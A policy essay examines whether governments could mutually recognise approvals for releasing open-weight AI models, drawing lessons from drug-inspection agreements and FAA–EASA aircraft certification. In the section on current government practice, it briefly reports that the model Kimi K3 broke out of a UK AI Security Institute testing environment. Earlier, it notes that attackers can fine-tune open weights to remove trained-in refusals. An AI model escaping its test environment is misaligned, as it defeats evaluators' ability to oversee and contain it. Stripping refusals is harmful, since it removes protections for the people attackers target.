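# Mutual recognition of open-weight AI release approvals: what drug and aviation agreements can and cannot teach

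## What a release approval is, and what accepting another country's would mean

Under a mutual recognition agreement, each party accepts the other's findings or approvals in place of its own. Drug regulators use such agreements to avoid inspecting the same factory twice, and aviation authorities use them to avoid certifying the same aircraft from scratch. No two governments are known to have agreed to accept each other's safety findings on an AI model, so anything written about such an agreement is either inference from the older cases or a proposal. Mutual recognition has become a practical question for AI because developers now publish some very capable models for anyone to download, and a model that one country allows to be released reaches all the others on the same day.

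### Weights, servers and copies

A large AI model is, for practical purposes, a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model gives useful outputs, and any computer powerful enough to hold the list can then run the model. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has at least two trillion weights, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

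Most people use an AI model through an app, or through software that calls an application programming interface (API), and the model runs on the developer's servers. Because the developer keeps the weights, it can watch for abuse, close an account, add a filter or withdraw the model. In an open-weight release, the developer gives up that control by publishing the weights, which are the trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Open source in the traditional sense also requires the materials that people need to study and rebuild the system, as The Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) explains. Businesses like open-weight models because they gain control over their data and operating costs, as Shivam (2026) points out in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*.

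Open-weight models also appeal to hackers, for much the same reason. Ding and Anderson note in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that attackers can run such a model locally and change its settings. They can also train it further on their own examples, which may remove the refusals the developer trained in.

Publishing a model's weights can't be undone. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once the weights are out. Deleting the original file doesn't affect the copies, and the developer can't update a copy unless the person who has it chooses to accept the update.

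A release approval here is a government body's decision that a developer may publish a model's weights. It rests on safety findings, which are a regulator's recorded results, such as a test score, an inspection report or a judgement about risk. A regulator can't undo a wrongly approved release, because copies of the weights are permanent. If it wrongly refuses a release, it can reverse the decision a month later, though the result is a month's delay and perhaps a lost market.

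### Harmonisation, reliance, mutual recognition

Suppose, only to define the terms, that a Canadian company wants to publish a model and that Canada and Japan each have a regulator for such releases.

If Canada and Japan have harmonised, they have agreed on a common test, such as a set of hacking exercises with the same pass mark. Each regulator still runs the exercises itself, and Japan has no duty to accept the Canadian score. Under reliance, the Japanese regulator reads the Canadian test report as evidence and may skip the exercises, but it makes its own decision and can still refuse approval. Under mutual recognition, each country has promised in advance to treat the other's result as its own. The Canadian body is then the home regulator, because the developer applied there, and the Japanese body is the accepting regulator.

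Under reliance, a Japanese official who doubts the Canadian report can act on those doubts, but under mutual recognition the official must use whatever procedure the agreement provides for them or break the agreement.

Open weights are harder to stop at a border than drugs or aircraft. When a country accepts a foreign drug approval, it lets the product in. But if a developer released a model's weights with Canadian approval, anyone in Japan with an internet connection could download them, whether or not Japan had accepted that approval. Japan's acceptance could therefore hardly work as a decision to admit the model. It would have to come before the release, as a promise not to object or as a share in Canada's decision.

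### What governments do before a release now

In the United States the main instrument is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Its third section directs several agencies to build a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for publishing a model.

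The US testing is therefore a review, and it may not cover open-weight models. According to unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, White House officials told leading US companies at a closed meeting on 4 August 2026 that the testing would not apply to open-weight models from their Chinese rivals (*China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, The Straits Times). Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports that the exemption also covers American open-weight models and that the White House has no current plan to publish the framework. Without a published text, outsiders cannot check the exemption. By contrast, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the US advocacy group ARI, asserts that the administration is "regularly preventing" frontier releases on unspecified criteria. The order does not give the administration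 that power, and the blueprint's summary offers no example, though informal pressure on a company would leave little trace in a published document.

If the reports are right, the United States currently makes no findings on open-weight releases under this framework, so a partner has none to accept. For models that are reviewed, the benchmark is classified. The order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers but does not mention foreign regulators.

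Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has examined at least one open-weight model. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 broke out of one of the institute's testing environments, though it did not try to breach other companies' websites. A partner government could use a result like that as a safety finding, but it is not an approval and does not by itself stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights. Evaluators also depend on developers for early access, which companies currently grant at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements, one release at a time, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Anyone can test an open-weight model after publication, but by then the result can no longer affect the decision to release it.

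China has come closest to requiring permission, through export control. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed that companies obtain a licence before exporting the weights of the largest or highest-ranking models. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes an interim duty, in force from the same day, to register exports of the listed technologies. Registration is not approval, and *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, distinguishes it from licensing and describes it as a way for the ministry to learn what is leaving the country. It is unclear whether posting weights on a public site triggers the duty, since ChinaTalk finds only a hint that it does, in a question on the registration form about exports made without a contract.

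The proposed licence would be a light one for open releases. It would not cover models already in the public domain, and open-source exports may qualify for automatic authorisation. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a state-media commentary in Global Times, describes this as "immediate approval upon filing". A regulator that approves on filing has made no safety finding. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports what sounds more like a real permission. It quotes an account affiliated with the state broadcaster as saying that the two companies obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights" by registering. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters, and the report included no independent confirmation.

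Beijing may yet go further. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, saw it moving in August towards security review of frontier open weights, with the most sensitive models confined to domestic use. But on 3 December 2026 Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the catalogue as a proposal. So in early December neither of the two countries that dominate the field appears to have had a general rule in force requiring a government safety judgement before weights could be published, though such a rule may exist elsewhere.

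### Proposals for a national approval

The idea of requiring approval before an AI model is released has been around for some years. Its advocates usually borrow it from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft types in the United States, or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs there. *Certified Safe* (2024) is an early and unusually detailed version. It defines approval regulation as a system where a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases even develop it, without a regulator's explicit approval based on experiments that demonstrate safety.

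Its plan follows the FAA's procedure for new aircraft. Before training a model above a large computing threshold, a developer needs authorisation and must supply a timeline, estimates of how capable the model will become and evidence of security. During training, the regulator and the developer draw up a list of requirements for legal deployment, and the developer plans an experiment to meet each one. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks them. If the model passes, the regulator issues a card that sets out the conditions of deployment, with instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards.

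In 1937 an American firm sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before sale, but gave the FDA only 60 days to turn a drug down. A 1962 law extended that to 180 days. The deadline matters for AI because an approval requirement with a time limit is only as strong as the staff who carry out the reviews.

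In 2026 the idea of release approval moved from policy papers into AI companies' own proposals. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, published a framework in June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026) describes it as an FAA-style testing regime under which the government could block or reverse deployments that fail. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory reviews of both open and proprietary models. OpenAI's blueprint, published eight days earlier, also calls for mandatory evaluation before release, by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But the center could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. Khan concludes that such a requirement constrains developers only as far as the agency's capacity allows.

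Much of this was clearly designed for hosted models. The government can order a company to reverse a deployment when the model runs on the company's servers. ARI's blueprint would also let officials halt a release or recall a model in an emergency, though the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. None of these powers would retrieve published weights, so nearly all the protection an FAA-style scheme could offer for an open-weight release would have to come from the steps before approval.

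### The case against any approval gate

Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, made the best-known objection at a security conference in Las Vegas in August 2026. He argued that a regulatory regime would strangle growth and innovation and would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the process that produced it. He has a point about rules with a test or a number written into them. Nguyen and colleagues, who want a regulator, concede much of this. They accept that the science of frontier assessment is unsettled, that benchmarks saturate, and that a one-time certificate fails for systems that keep changing. They propose certifying a developer's processes and its continuous monitoring rather than one model at one point in time.

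That remedy suits a model on a company's servers better than one the company has given away, since the developer can't monitor the copies. A published file does not change, though, so a test score remains accurate for that file. But once people have trained the model further or connected it to better tools, the score may no longer reflect what they can do with it.

Other critics focus less on speed than on the value of openness. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the greater danger is government favouring one way of building AI over another, which would harm innovation and liberty. It adds that open models are cheaper and easier to adapt, and make it harder for any government to control access to information. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights count as speech under US law,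 but argues that any licensing regime should include free-speech protections regardless. The companies that ask for approval requirements also stand to gain from them. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe, in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, accepts that many of the safety concerns are sincere but points out that cheap open models threaten the closed laboratories' business.

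A motive doesn't settle whether the danger is real. The evidence of cyber risk has grown since the Biden administration's main report on open weights, which advised against restricting their wide availability, according to CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*. Ding and Anderson report that researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. This shows that attackers used the model, but not that they would have failed without it, which is what a regulator weighing a refusal would want to know.

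The argument from competition bears most directly on cooperation between countries. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* warns that American fear of open models helps China gain ground. The Tom's Hardware article cites an estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models trail the leading closed American ones by just over four months. If that is about right, a country that refuses a release on its own gains a few months at most before someone elsewhere publishes an equally capable model, and its own developers lose out. This is a strong argument against requiring approval in a single country, but a much weaker one against a requirement that several countries enforce together, and an advocate of mutual recognition would start from that difference.

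Running an approval system together means trusting another country's regulator, and Nguyen and colleagues expect that to be hard even among allies. They predict that Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards. Allies might more readily accept a finding from a government laboratory. They might also accept a model's score on a hacking test more readily than a judgement that its overall risk is acceptable, and might agree to be bound by a refusal but not by an approval. A proposal that countries "recognise each other's AI approvals" therefore needs to specify whose findings count, what they cover and whom they bind.

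## How drug regulators accept each other's inspections and reviews

Drug regulators have settled those questions separately for each kind of work they do. They share technical standards widely and accept factory inspections by regulators they have vetted, but outside the European Union they seldom promise to accept one another's approvals.

### A common file

A company that wants to sell a new drug sends the regulator a dossier of laboratory results, animal studies, clinical trials and manufacturing details. Before the 1990s, a company selling in several countries often had to rearrange the dossier for each one, and sometimes repeat studies. In 1990, regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States founded the body now called the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) to deal with this. Its members agree on guidelines for matters such as how long to store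 a drug before judging its stability, or which records to keep in a clinical trial. They also agreed on a common layout for the dossier, the Common Technical Document. It has five modules, one for each region's own forms and the others for the summaries, the manufacturing data, the laboratory and animal studies, and the clinical trials.

The common file only harmonises applications. Japanese and American reviewers can find the same trial report in the same place, and each can still refuse the drug. But the shared format makes it easier for one regulator to understand another's review, since both have asked similar questions about similar data. AI regulators have no such file, and governments would probably need to agree on how to run and write up a hacking test before they could agree to accept each other's results.

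### Inspectors who vet each other

A regulator can't tell from a dossier whether a factory will make the drug properly. Inspectors therefore visit to check that the factory follows good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules on equipment, raw materials, testing and record-keeping that keep batches consistent. A single factory may supply dozens of countries, and each has a reason to send its own inspectors.

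European inspectorates began to tackle this duplication before ICH existed. According to ISPE's *The Growing Influence of PIC/S in Asia Pacific*, the Pharmaceutical Inspection Convention dates from 1970 and took effect the following year, and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S) extended it in 1995. Pharmexcil, an Indian export body, describes the Convention as a treaty under which countries recognise each other's inspections, and the Scheme as an informal arrangement between health authorities for exchanging information. The informal arrangement avoided a legal obstacle, because EU member states could no longer make such treaties with non-EU countries on their own. The Scheme now has more than 50 member authorities, including the FDA, according to the FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023).

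An authority applying to join PIC/S fills in a questionnaire and assesses itself against an audit checklist. PIC/S then examines the authority's legislation, inspection and licensing system, and inspector training, and sends a delegation to watch its inspectors at work in factories. A committee of members decides whether to admit the applicant. If two members have assessed it under another programme within the past five years, the committee may rely on their reports and skip the visit. Authorities unsure whether they are ready can first go through a pre-accession check, which lasts up to two years and identifies gaps but does not help fill them. PIC/S explains this effort by saying that confidence requires "thorough knowledge of each other's inspection systems", in guidance quoted in *New Guidance Explains How Regulators Can Begin the Process to Join PIC/S* (Mezher, 2020).

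PIC/S membership does not oblige a regulator to accept anyone else's inspections. PIC/S has adopted a guide to assessing foreign factories from documents, without a visit, but its use is voluntary, according to Citeline's *New PIC/S Guide Offers Framework For Voluntary Reliance On Foreign GMP Inspections*. Regulators have made binding commitments mostly in bilateral agreements.

### The EU–US inspection agreement

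The European Community and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement in May 1998, and it came into force that December. It covered six sectors, including telecommunications equipment and recreational boats, and one annex dealt with drug factories. *Mutual Recognition Agreement* (1999), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, describes a three-year plan for the FDA to judge whether the inspection system in each of the 15 member states was equivalent to its own. After that, each side would normally endorse the other's inspection reports.

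The annex defined "equivalent" as sufficiently comparable, which left much to the judgment of whoever made the comparison. Eight months in, the FDA had about 30 criteria but had not decided how to apply them. Its officials told the GAO that they had not yet worked out which features of their own system a European one would need to have. The two sides also couldn't agree on a definition of good manufacturing practice, so they attributed one definition to each party. The FDA expected to spend about $10 million by the end of the first year of operation, mostly on staff. Public Citizen, a US consumer group, raised concerns at a public meeting in December 1999.

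The transition ended on 30 November 2001 with almost nothing achieved. The European Commission's *Mutual Recognition Agreements (MRAs) and Key Elements* (2004) recorded that the EU had repeatedly asked the FDA for a programme to evaluate the member states, most recently in March 2003, and that the FDA still seemed to be considering it. Only the two sides' system for alerting each other to defective drugs was running. By then the EU's similar agreements with Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland, Canada and Japan were all in operation, though the Canadian and Japanese ones had started late.

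The EU's other partners did accept foreign inspections. They mostly exchanged certificates, short statements that a factory complied, and asked for the full report only when they had a reason. The FDA wanted the reports. The National Academies' *Regulating Medicines in a Globalized World* (2020) found that, two decades later, the EU–US agreement was still the only one of its kind that didn't rest mainly on certificates. PharmTech, a trade magazine, lists the protection of commercial secrets as a difficulty for both sides but gives more weight to the FDA's doubts about whether every national authority in the EU was competent. Those doubts grew when ten more countries joined the Union in 2004.

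US law had to change before the FDA could readily share its inspection reports. These reports can describe secret manufacturing processes, and the FDA needed the company's written consent to pass such details to a foreign government. In 2012 Congress lifted that requirement for certain information about drug inspections. The FDA must first certify that the foreign government has the legal authority and the "demonstrated ability" to protect trade secrets, and then obtain its written promise to protect them. The FDA has done both for the human-drug regulators of every EU country.

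In September 2014 the EU invited the FDA to observe the EU's audits of its own inspectorates. The auditors used 78 indicators, based on the PIC/S assessment programme with an EU addendum, so the FDA did not have to invent a test for each country. It could watch the existing audits and then carry out its own review.

The renegotiated annex, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Decision No 1/2017* (2017), reduced the criteria to seven. An authority needs the legal power to inspect, proper handling of conflicts of interest, the ability to evaluate risks, oversight of the factories in its territory, enough resources, trained inspectors, and the means to act against bad drugs. The American side now judged whether a European authority was "capable" instead of whether it was equivalent, and a capable authority does not have to follow the same procedures as the FDA.

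Each national authority had to send the FDA the report of an audit that the FDA had been allowed to observe. It also sent a signed conflict-of-interest questionnaire, four inspection reports, its procedures for training inspectors and finalising reports, the training files of the inspectors concerned, and a list of its factories. The FDA had 70 days from receiving the translation to assess the material, and its two assessment teams could handle two countries at a time. The EU checked the FDA through a single audit and a comparison of legal requirements, finishing in the summer of 2017.

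The negotiators seem to have learned from the first attempt, because they attached consequences to delay. If the FDA had not assessed at least eight authorities by 1 November 2017, recognition would not begin until it had. If it had not assessed all the authorities by 15 July 2019, the annex would lapse, provided the authorities had sent complete files on time. European importers would also have to keep retesting batches of American drugs until the FDA had recognised every member state, so American exporters had a reason to want even the smallest assessed.

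The FDA recognised the first eight countries on the due date, including the United Kingdom, then still an EU member. It recognised the last, Slovakia, on 11 July 2019, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026). That was four days before the annex could have lapsed. Some recognitions were narrow. In its public list, *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*, the FDA accepts Slovak human-drug inspections only for certain active ingredients, made by chemical synthesis in single-product plants and meant for drugs taken by mouth. Malta's recognition excludes sterile drugs, biological products and highly potent ones. Nobody outside the FDA can tell what it would have done about Slovakia without a deadline, but partial recognition presumably let it finish on time without accepting work it had doubts about.

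### What acceptance covers

Under the annex, accepting another authority's inspection document means relying on its factual findings. If a French inspector reports mould in a room where workers fill vials, the FDA can accept that the mould was there and decide for itself what to do about it. Neither side has to copy the other's enforcement, and their tools differ. When an EU authority issues a statement of non-compliance, the factory's products can no longer be marketed in the EU, whereas an FDA warning letter is advisory.

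A regulator can decline a particular report if it has grounds, such as inconsistencies in the text or defects found in the drug on the market. It can also suspend its recognition of an authority altogether. In both cases it must give the other side written reasons. It keeps the right to inspect any factory itself, but is supposed to do so only exceptionally. To stay recognised, a national authority must be audited every five or six years. Disputes go to a joint committee rather than a court or neutral body. Each side has one vote, and decisions must be unanimous. If the EU formally objects to an FDA assessment and the committee can't resolve the objection, the annex ends, normally three months later.

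None of this extends to marketing approvals. Even among inspections, the FDA's recognition covers only routine surveillance visits, which check that a factory follows the rules. Before it approves a drug, the FDA may also inspect the plant to confirm that the data in the application are authentic and that the plant can make that product consistently. It has to tailor this pre-approval inspection to the application and complete it within a legal deadline. Under the annex, either side may ask the other to carry one out, but *Despite MRA*, an article on an industry website, reports that the two sides paused work on including these inspections and that little has happened since. A safety finding on an unreleased AI model would resemble a pre-approval inspection more than routine surveillance, because a decision with a deadline would depend on it. Drafters of an AI agreement would therefore start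 with the kind of inspection that the FDA and the EU have had the most trouble sharing.

The agreement has covered veterinary medicines since May 2023, and the FDA finished assessing the EU's veterinary authorities on 29 May 2026. Since October 2025, EU authorities have also been able to rely on FDA inspections in third countries such as India, voluntarily and case by case. The agreement still excludes human vaccines and plasma products. PharmTech (2019) describes a National Academies panel that wanted the agreement extended and wanted companies to let regulators share unredacted reports.

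There is little evidence of the agreement's effects. In *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex*, Abdoo (2019), an FDA official, counted 157 inspections in the EU that the FDA had deferred after reading its partners' reports. He also noted that the National Academies had found a surprising lack of data on how such agreements perform. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, inspections under the FDA's recognition agreements rose from 44 in the 2022 fiscal year to 198 in 2024. These figures show how much work the agreement has spared the FDA, but they can't show whether a European inspector passed a factory that an American would have failed, which is how one would measure false approvals.

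### Approvals that bind other countries

In the European Union, one country's approval of a drug can bind another. The EU has had common rules on medicines since 1965, a response to the thalidomide disaster, and the current ones are in *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001). A company with an approval in one member state, the reference state, can ask others to recognise it. The reference state sends them its assessment report, and they then have 90 days to recognise the approval or object that the drug may endanger public health (legalblog.ie, *Community code relating to medicinal products for human use*).

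An objecting country must show "a potential serious risk to public health". A European Commission guideline (2006) defines this as a significant probability that a serious hazard will affect public health. The country must explain its reasons in detail to the reference state, the other countries and the applicant. Merely wanting one more trial would not normally be sufficient grounds for an objection.

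The dispute goes first to a coordination group of the member states, which has 60 days to reach agreement. If it can't, the EMA's scientific committee gives an opinion, and the European Commission then makes a decision that binds the countries involved. Countries that accepted the reference state's report may approve the drug in the meantime. This is a tolerable compromise for drugs, since most of the pills sold in Spain stay in Spain. But if two countries approved an open-weight release while a third was still objecting, people in the third country could download the weights anyway, and its objection would come too late to keep the model out.

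This procedure depends on common standards and EU institutions that a treaty between separate countries wouldn't supply. The standards for quality, safety and efficacy are the same in every member state, so the Commission argues that member states should generally be able to recognise each other's approvals. The EMA's committee can address scientific disputes that the national authorities can't resolve. If a government ignores the outcome, the Commission can take that government to the Court of Justice. The EU and the United States have no such arrangement for drug inspections, so if they can't resolve a dispute, they can only end the annex or accept the disagreement.

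The EU assesses its most novel drugs centrally rather than through mutual recognition. Biotechnology products and new cancer drugs, among others, must go through the centralised procedure, in which the EMA's committee evaluates the application within 210 days and the Commission decides for the whole Union. EUPATI's *EU Regulatory procedures for a marketing authorisation (MA)* describes the steps. Frontier AI models are new and hard to assess, so they seem better suited to that route than to a chain of national approvals. The European Parliament (2024) has voted on a revision of the medicines legislation, so the periods given here may change, though the EMA was still citing the 2001 directive in June 2026.

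### Sharing the review and keeping the decision

Elsewhere, regulators that want to save effort on approvals usually choose reliance. In Project Orbis, which the FDA set up in 2019 for cancer drugs, a company applies to the FDA and one or more partner regulators, such as those of Australia, Canada or the United Kingdom, at about the same time. The reviewers discuss the application together, and then each regulator makes its own decision. In the Access Consortium, the regulators of Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom divide up the dossier. One might review the manufacturing data while another reviews the clinical trials. They comment on each other's reports before each makes its own decision.

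The United Kingdom's International Recognition Procedure, which opened in January 2024, relies most heavily on foreign work, since the British regulator starts from an approval already given in Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland or the United States. The regulator aims to decide within 60 days if that approval is recent and straightforward, and within 110 days if it is older or more complicated. EU law, by comparison, gives a national authority up to 210 days for a full review. The British regulator can still refuse the drug, and the other countries have not promised to accept British approvals in return. Regulators with few staff can also rely on foreign reviews, and the World Health Organization grades authorities partly to help them choose whose reviews to use.

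Agreeing with a foreign regulator does not always save time. *FDA first to global follow-on* looked at cancer drugs that other regulators approved after the FDA. Of 18 Australian approvals, five matched the FDA's in both evidence and analysis. Those five took a median of 394 days, against 382 for the rest, though the samples are small. Of 28 EMA approvals, 19 relied on the same main trials as the FDA but differed in at least one part of the analysis.

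### How often the FDA and the EMA agree

A regulator gives up little by promising to accept another's approvals if the two would have reached the same decisions anyway. Kashoki and colleagues (2020) compared how the two largest Western drug regulators, the FDA and the EMA, handled new drug applications that both received between 2014 and 2016, looking at the decisions, the types of approval and the uses approved. The agencies agreed on whether to approve in 91–98% of cases. They differed mostly because they drew different conclusions about efficacy from the same data, or because the company had sent them different clinical data.

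Some of that agreement is expected by chance. If each agency approved 90% of applications and their decisions were statistically independent, both would approve 81% and both would refuse 1%, so they would agree 82% of the time. Companies are also likely to send both agencies the drugs they expect to succeed.

The two agencies agree much less often when the evidence is at an earlier stage. Both can give a promising drug a special status during development, which brings extra support. *Considering Global Development* compared 176 requests that went to both agencies. They agreed on 112 (63.6%), granting 55 and denying 57. Because grants and refusals were so evenly balanced, two agencies deciding independently would have agreed about half the time at most. The researchers examined records for 58 of the disagreements and found that the company had submitted different data in only seven. In 13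 others, the main reason was a difference in how the agencies ran their schemes. A request for special status isn't an application for approval, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, a regulator judging an AI model before release would also have early evidence, and would have to predict what people will do with the model once they can modify it.

The FDA and the EMA reached opposite decisions on the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm from the same data. Its maker, Biogen, had stopped both late-stage trials early because they seemed bound to fail, and later analyses gave inconsistent results. According to *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, the FDA accepted the drug's effect on plaques in the brain as a sign of likely benefit and approved it in 2021, on condition that the company confirm the benefit afterwards. The EMA saw too little evidence that removing the plaques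 helped patients, worried about abnormalities on brain scans, and came out against the drug. Neither agency disputed that the plaques had shrunk. An agreement to accept only each other's factual findings would therefore have allowed both decisions, whereas one that bound the EU to accept American approvals would have put Aduhelm on sale in Europe against the EMA's judgement.

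## How aviation authorities accept each other's aircraft certificates

Aviation authorities go further than drug regulators by accepting many of each other's approvals as well as inspection findings. For routine design changes, the second authority neither repeats the review nor issues its own certificate. It still reviews new types of airliner, and authorities have done so more closely since two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed.

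### The Chicago Convention

An aircraft that flies between two countries comes under the rules of both. Every aircraft on an international flight carries a certificate of airworthiness from the country that registered it. Article 33 of the Convention on International Civil Aviation, negotiated in Chicago in 1944, requires other member countries to recognise that certificate if the requirements behind it are "equal or above the minimum standards" set under the Convention. This wording appears in *Enhancing Regulatory Capacity Through Recognition of Equivalence*, a paper that South Africa submitted to the assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets those standards. Another ICAO assembly paper describes the result as a system of mutual trust and recognition.

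Annex 8 to the Convention sets broad standards for aircraft design, and governments write the detailed engineering codes. Article 38 requires a country that departs from an ICAO standard to notify the organisation, so that other countries know where its rules fall short. The notices depend on governments reporting on themselves, though ICAO also audits them and the United States keeps its own ratings of foreign authorities.

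Article 33 covers individual aircraft arriving from abroad. It lets an American-registered business jet land in Montreal, but it doesn't oblige Canada to let a Canadian owner register the same model. Canada must first approve the design. That approval, called a type certificate, is the closest thing in aviation to a release approval because it covers a design that the maker will then copy many times.

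The country where an aircraft is designed, known as the state of design, issues the first type certificate and vouches for the design's safety. Other countries usually validate that decision, but they may refuse or ask for more data (Lampert and Shepardson, 2026, *Transport Canada certifies Gulfstream G700 and G800 jets after Trump spat*). If a defect turns up after approval, the state of design must send corrective instructions to the countries that have the type on their registers, and those countries report faults back to it.

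### What the EU and the United States promised each other

The Convention sets a minimum, and governments that want to accept more of each other's work sign bilateral agreements. The United States once had separate agreements with 15 European countries, the oldest an exchange of notes with Spain in 1957. A single agreement, the *Agreement Between the United States of America and the European Community* (FAA), replaced them. The two sides signed it in June 2008, and it came into force on 1 May 2011 (European Union, 2018).

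Under Article 4, each side accepts approvals and findings of compliance made by the other's agency, on terms set out in annexes. The agencies are the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), and a finding of compliance is a determination that a design meets a particular rule. Neither side has to accept the other's standards unless an annex provides otherwise. So the FAA can check a Boeing door against the European rule on doors, and EASA will treat the result as its own finding without agreeing that the American rule is good enough.

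Article 4 also covers work that the agencies delegate to companies. The FAA appoints "designees", who may be employees of the manufacturer, to make some findings on its behalf. Europe has its own system of approved design organisations. Each side recognised the other's system as it stood when the agreement took effect, and promised to give those companies' findings the same validity as findings by officials. Only delegation systems introduced later would need confidence-building measures. By accepting the FAA's work, EASA therefore also accepted some of Boeing's work on Boeing's own aircraft.

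*Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification* (FAA and EASA, 2019), which combines the sixth revision and its amendments, gives the practical details. The authority of the state of design is the certificating authority, and the one asked to accept its work is the validating authority. When a Boeing aircraft is sold in Europe, the FAA is the certificating authority and EASA is the validating authority. The roles are reversed for an Airbus sold in America. The certificating authority first sets the list of rules the design must meet, including any exemptions. The project then takes one of three routes, depending mainly on whether it counts as "basic".

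| Route | What goes through it | What the validating authority does |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Minor design changes, basic changes by the company that holds the certificate, most repair designs, certain replacement parts | Issues no approval of its own |
| Streamlined validation | Other basic projects, such as some modifications that need their own certificate | Issues its certificate on the strength of the first one, without a technical review |
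| Technical validation | Non-basic projects, including new types with features it wants to check | Examines selected parts of the design, then decides on its own certificate |

The examples of acceptance come from an EASA answer written for American applicants. In the terms used earlier, acceptance is mutual recognition, and streamlined validation is much the same but adds a certificate. Technical validation is closer to reliance, because the second authority studies part of the evidence and can still object.

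In a technical validation, the validating authority concentrates on rules that differ significantly between the two systems and on "safety emphasis items", rather than examining everything again. Safety emphasis items are subjects it wants to check on every product of a certain class, and the FAA publishes a list of them for European airliners. An importer therefore knows in advance roughly what the second authority will ask about, but a published list could also lead reviewers to overlook a danger that nobody had thought to include.

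The authorities check the two lighter routes afterwards. At least once a year, the validating authority samples approvals from a list of those it accepted without review and requests the files to check whether the other authority followed the procedures, for example whether it correctly classified a project as basic. It may not use the results to question an existing certificate unless it finds an unsafe condition. Such an audit can catch a misclassified project, but it is less likely to catch a mistaken engineering judgement in a correctly classified one.

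Both sides also agreed to measure the work validation took, with the stated aim of reducing it. For non-basic projects, they would record the hours the validating authority spent. For new types, they would also record its flight-test hours and the number of new issues it formally raised. A drop in the number of issues would therefore count as an improvement, whether the aircraft had fewer problems or the validator had missed some. The revision took effect in March 2018. When it was signed, AviTrader (2017) reported that the revision would allow more approvals without the second authority's technical involvement.

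When engineers from the two authorities disagree, they refer the question to their managers, who can escalate it level by level to a joint Certification Oversight Board. Each authority has the final say on what its own rules mean. Disputes that the agencies can't settle go to a Bilateral Oversight Board, which the FAA and the European Commission co-chair. Each side has one vote and decisions need consensus, much as in the drug agreement.

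If the two sides to the aviation agreement cannot settle a dispute, either can give written reasons and, 30 days later, stop accepting the disputed approvals without ending the whole agreement. Approvals made before acceptance stops remain valid. Ending the whole agreement takes 60 days' notice. Neither procedure suits an emergency, so Article 15 separately allows each side to act immediately against a danger, provided it tells the other within 15 days.

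### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Boeing gave it larger engines and mounted them further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS used only one sensor at a time to measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air, although the aircraft had two.

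The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. During development Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, and key FAA officials did not know about the change. The FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual and certified the aircraft in March 2017. EASA followed within weeks, under the agreement that gave delegated findings the same validity as official ones. Canada followed within months. John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University, told The Canadian Press' *Fact File* (2026) that Canada had essentially rubber-stamped the certification.

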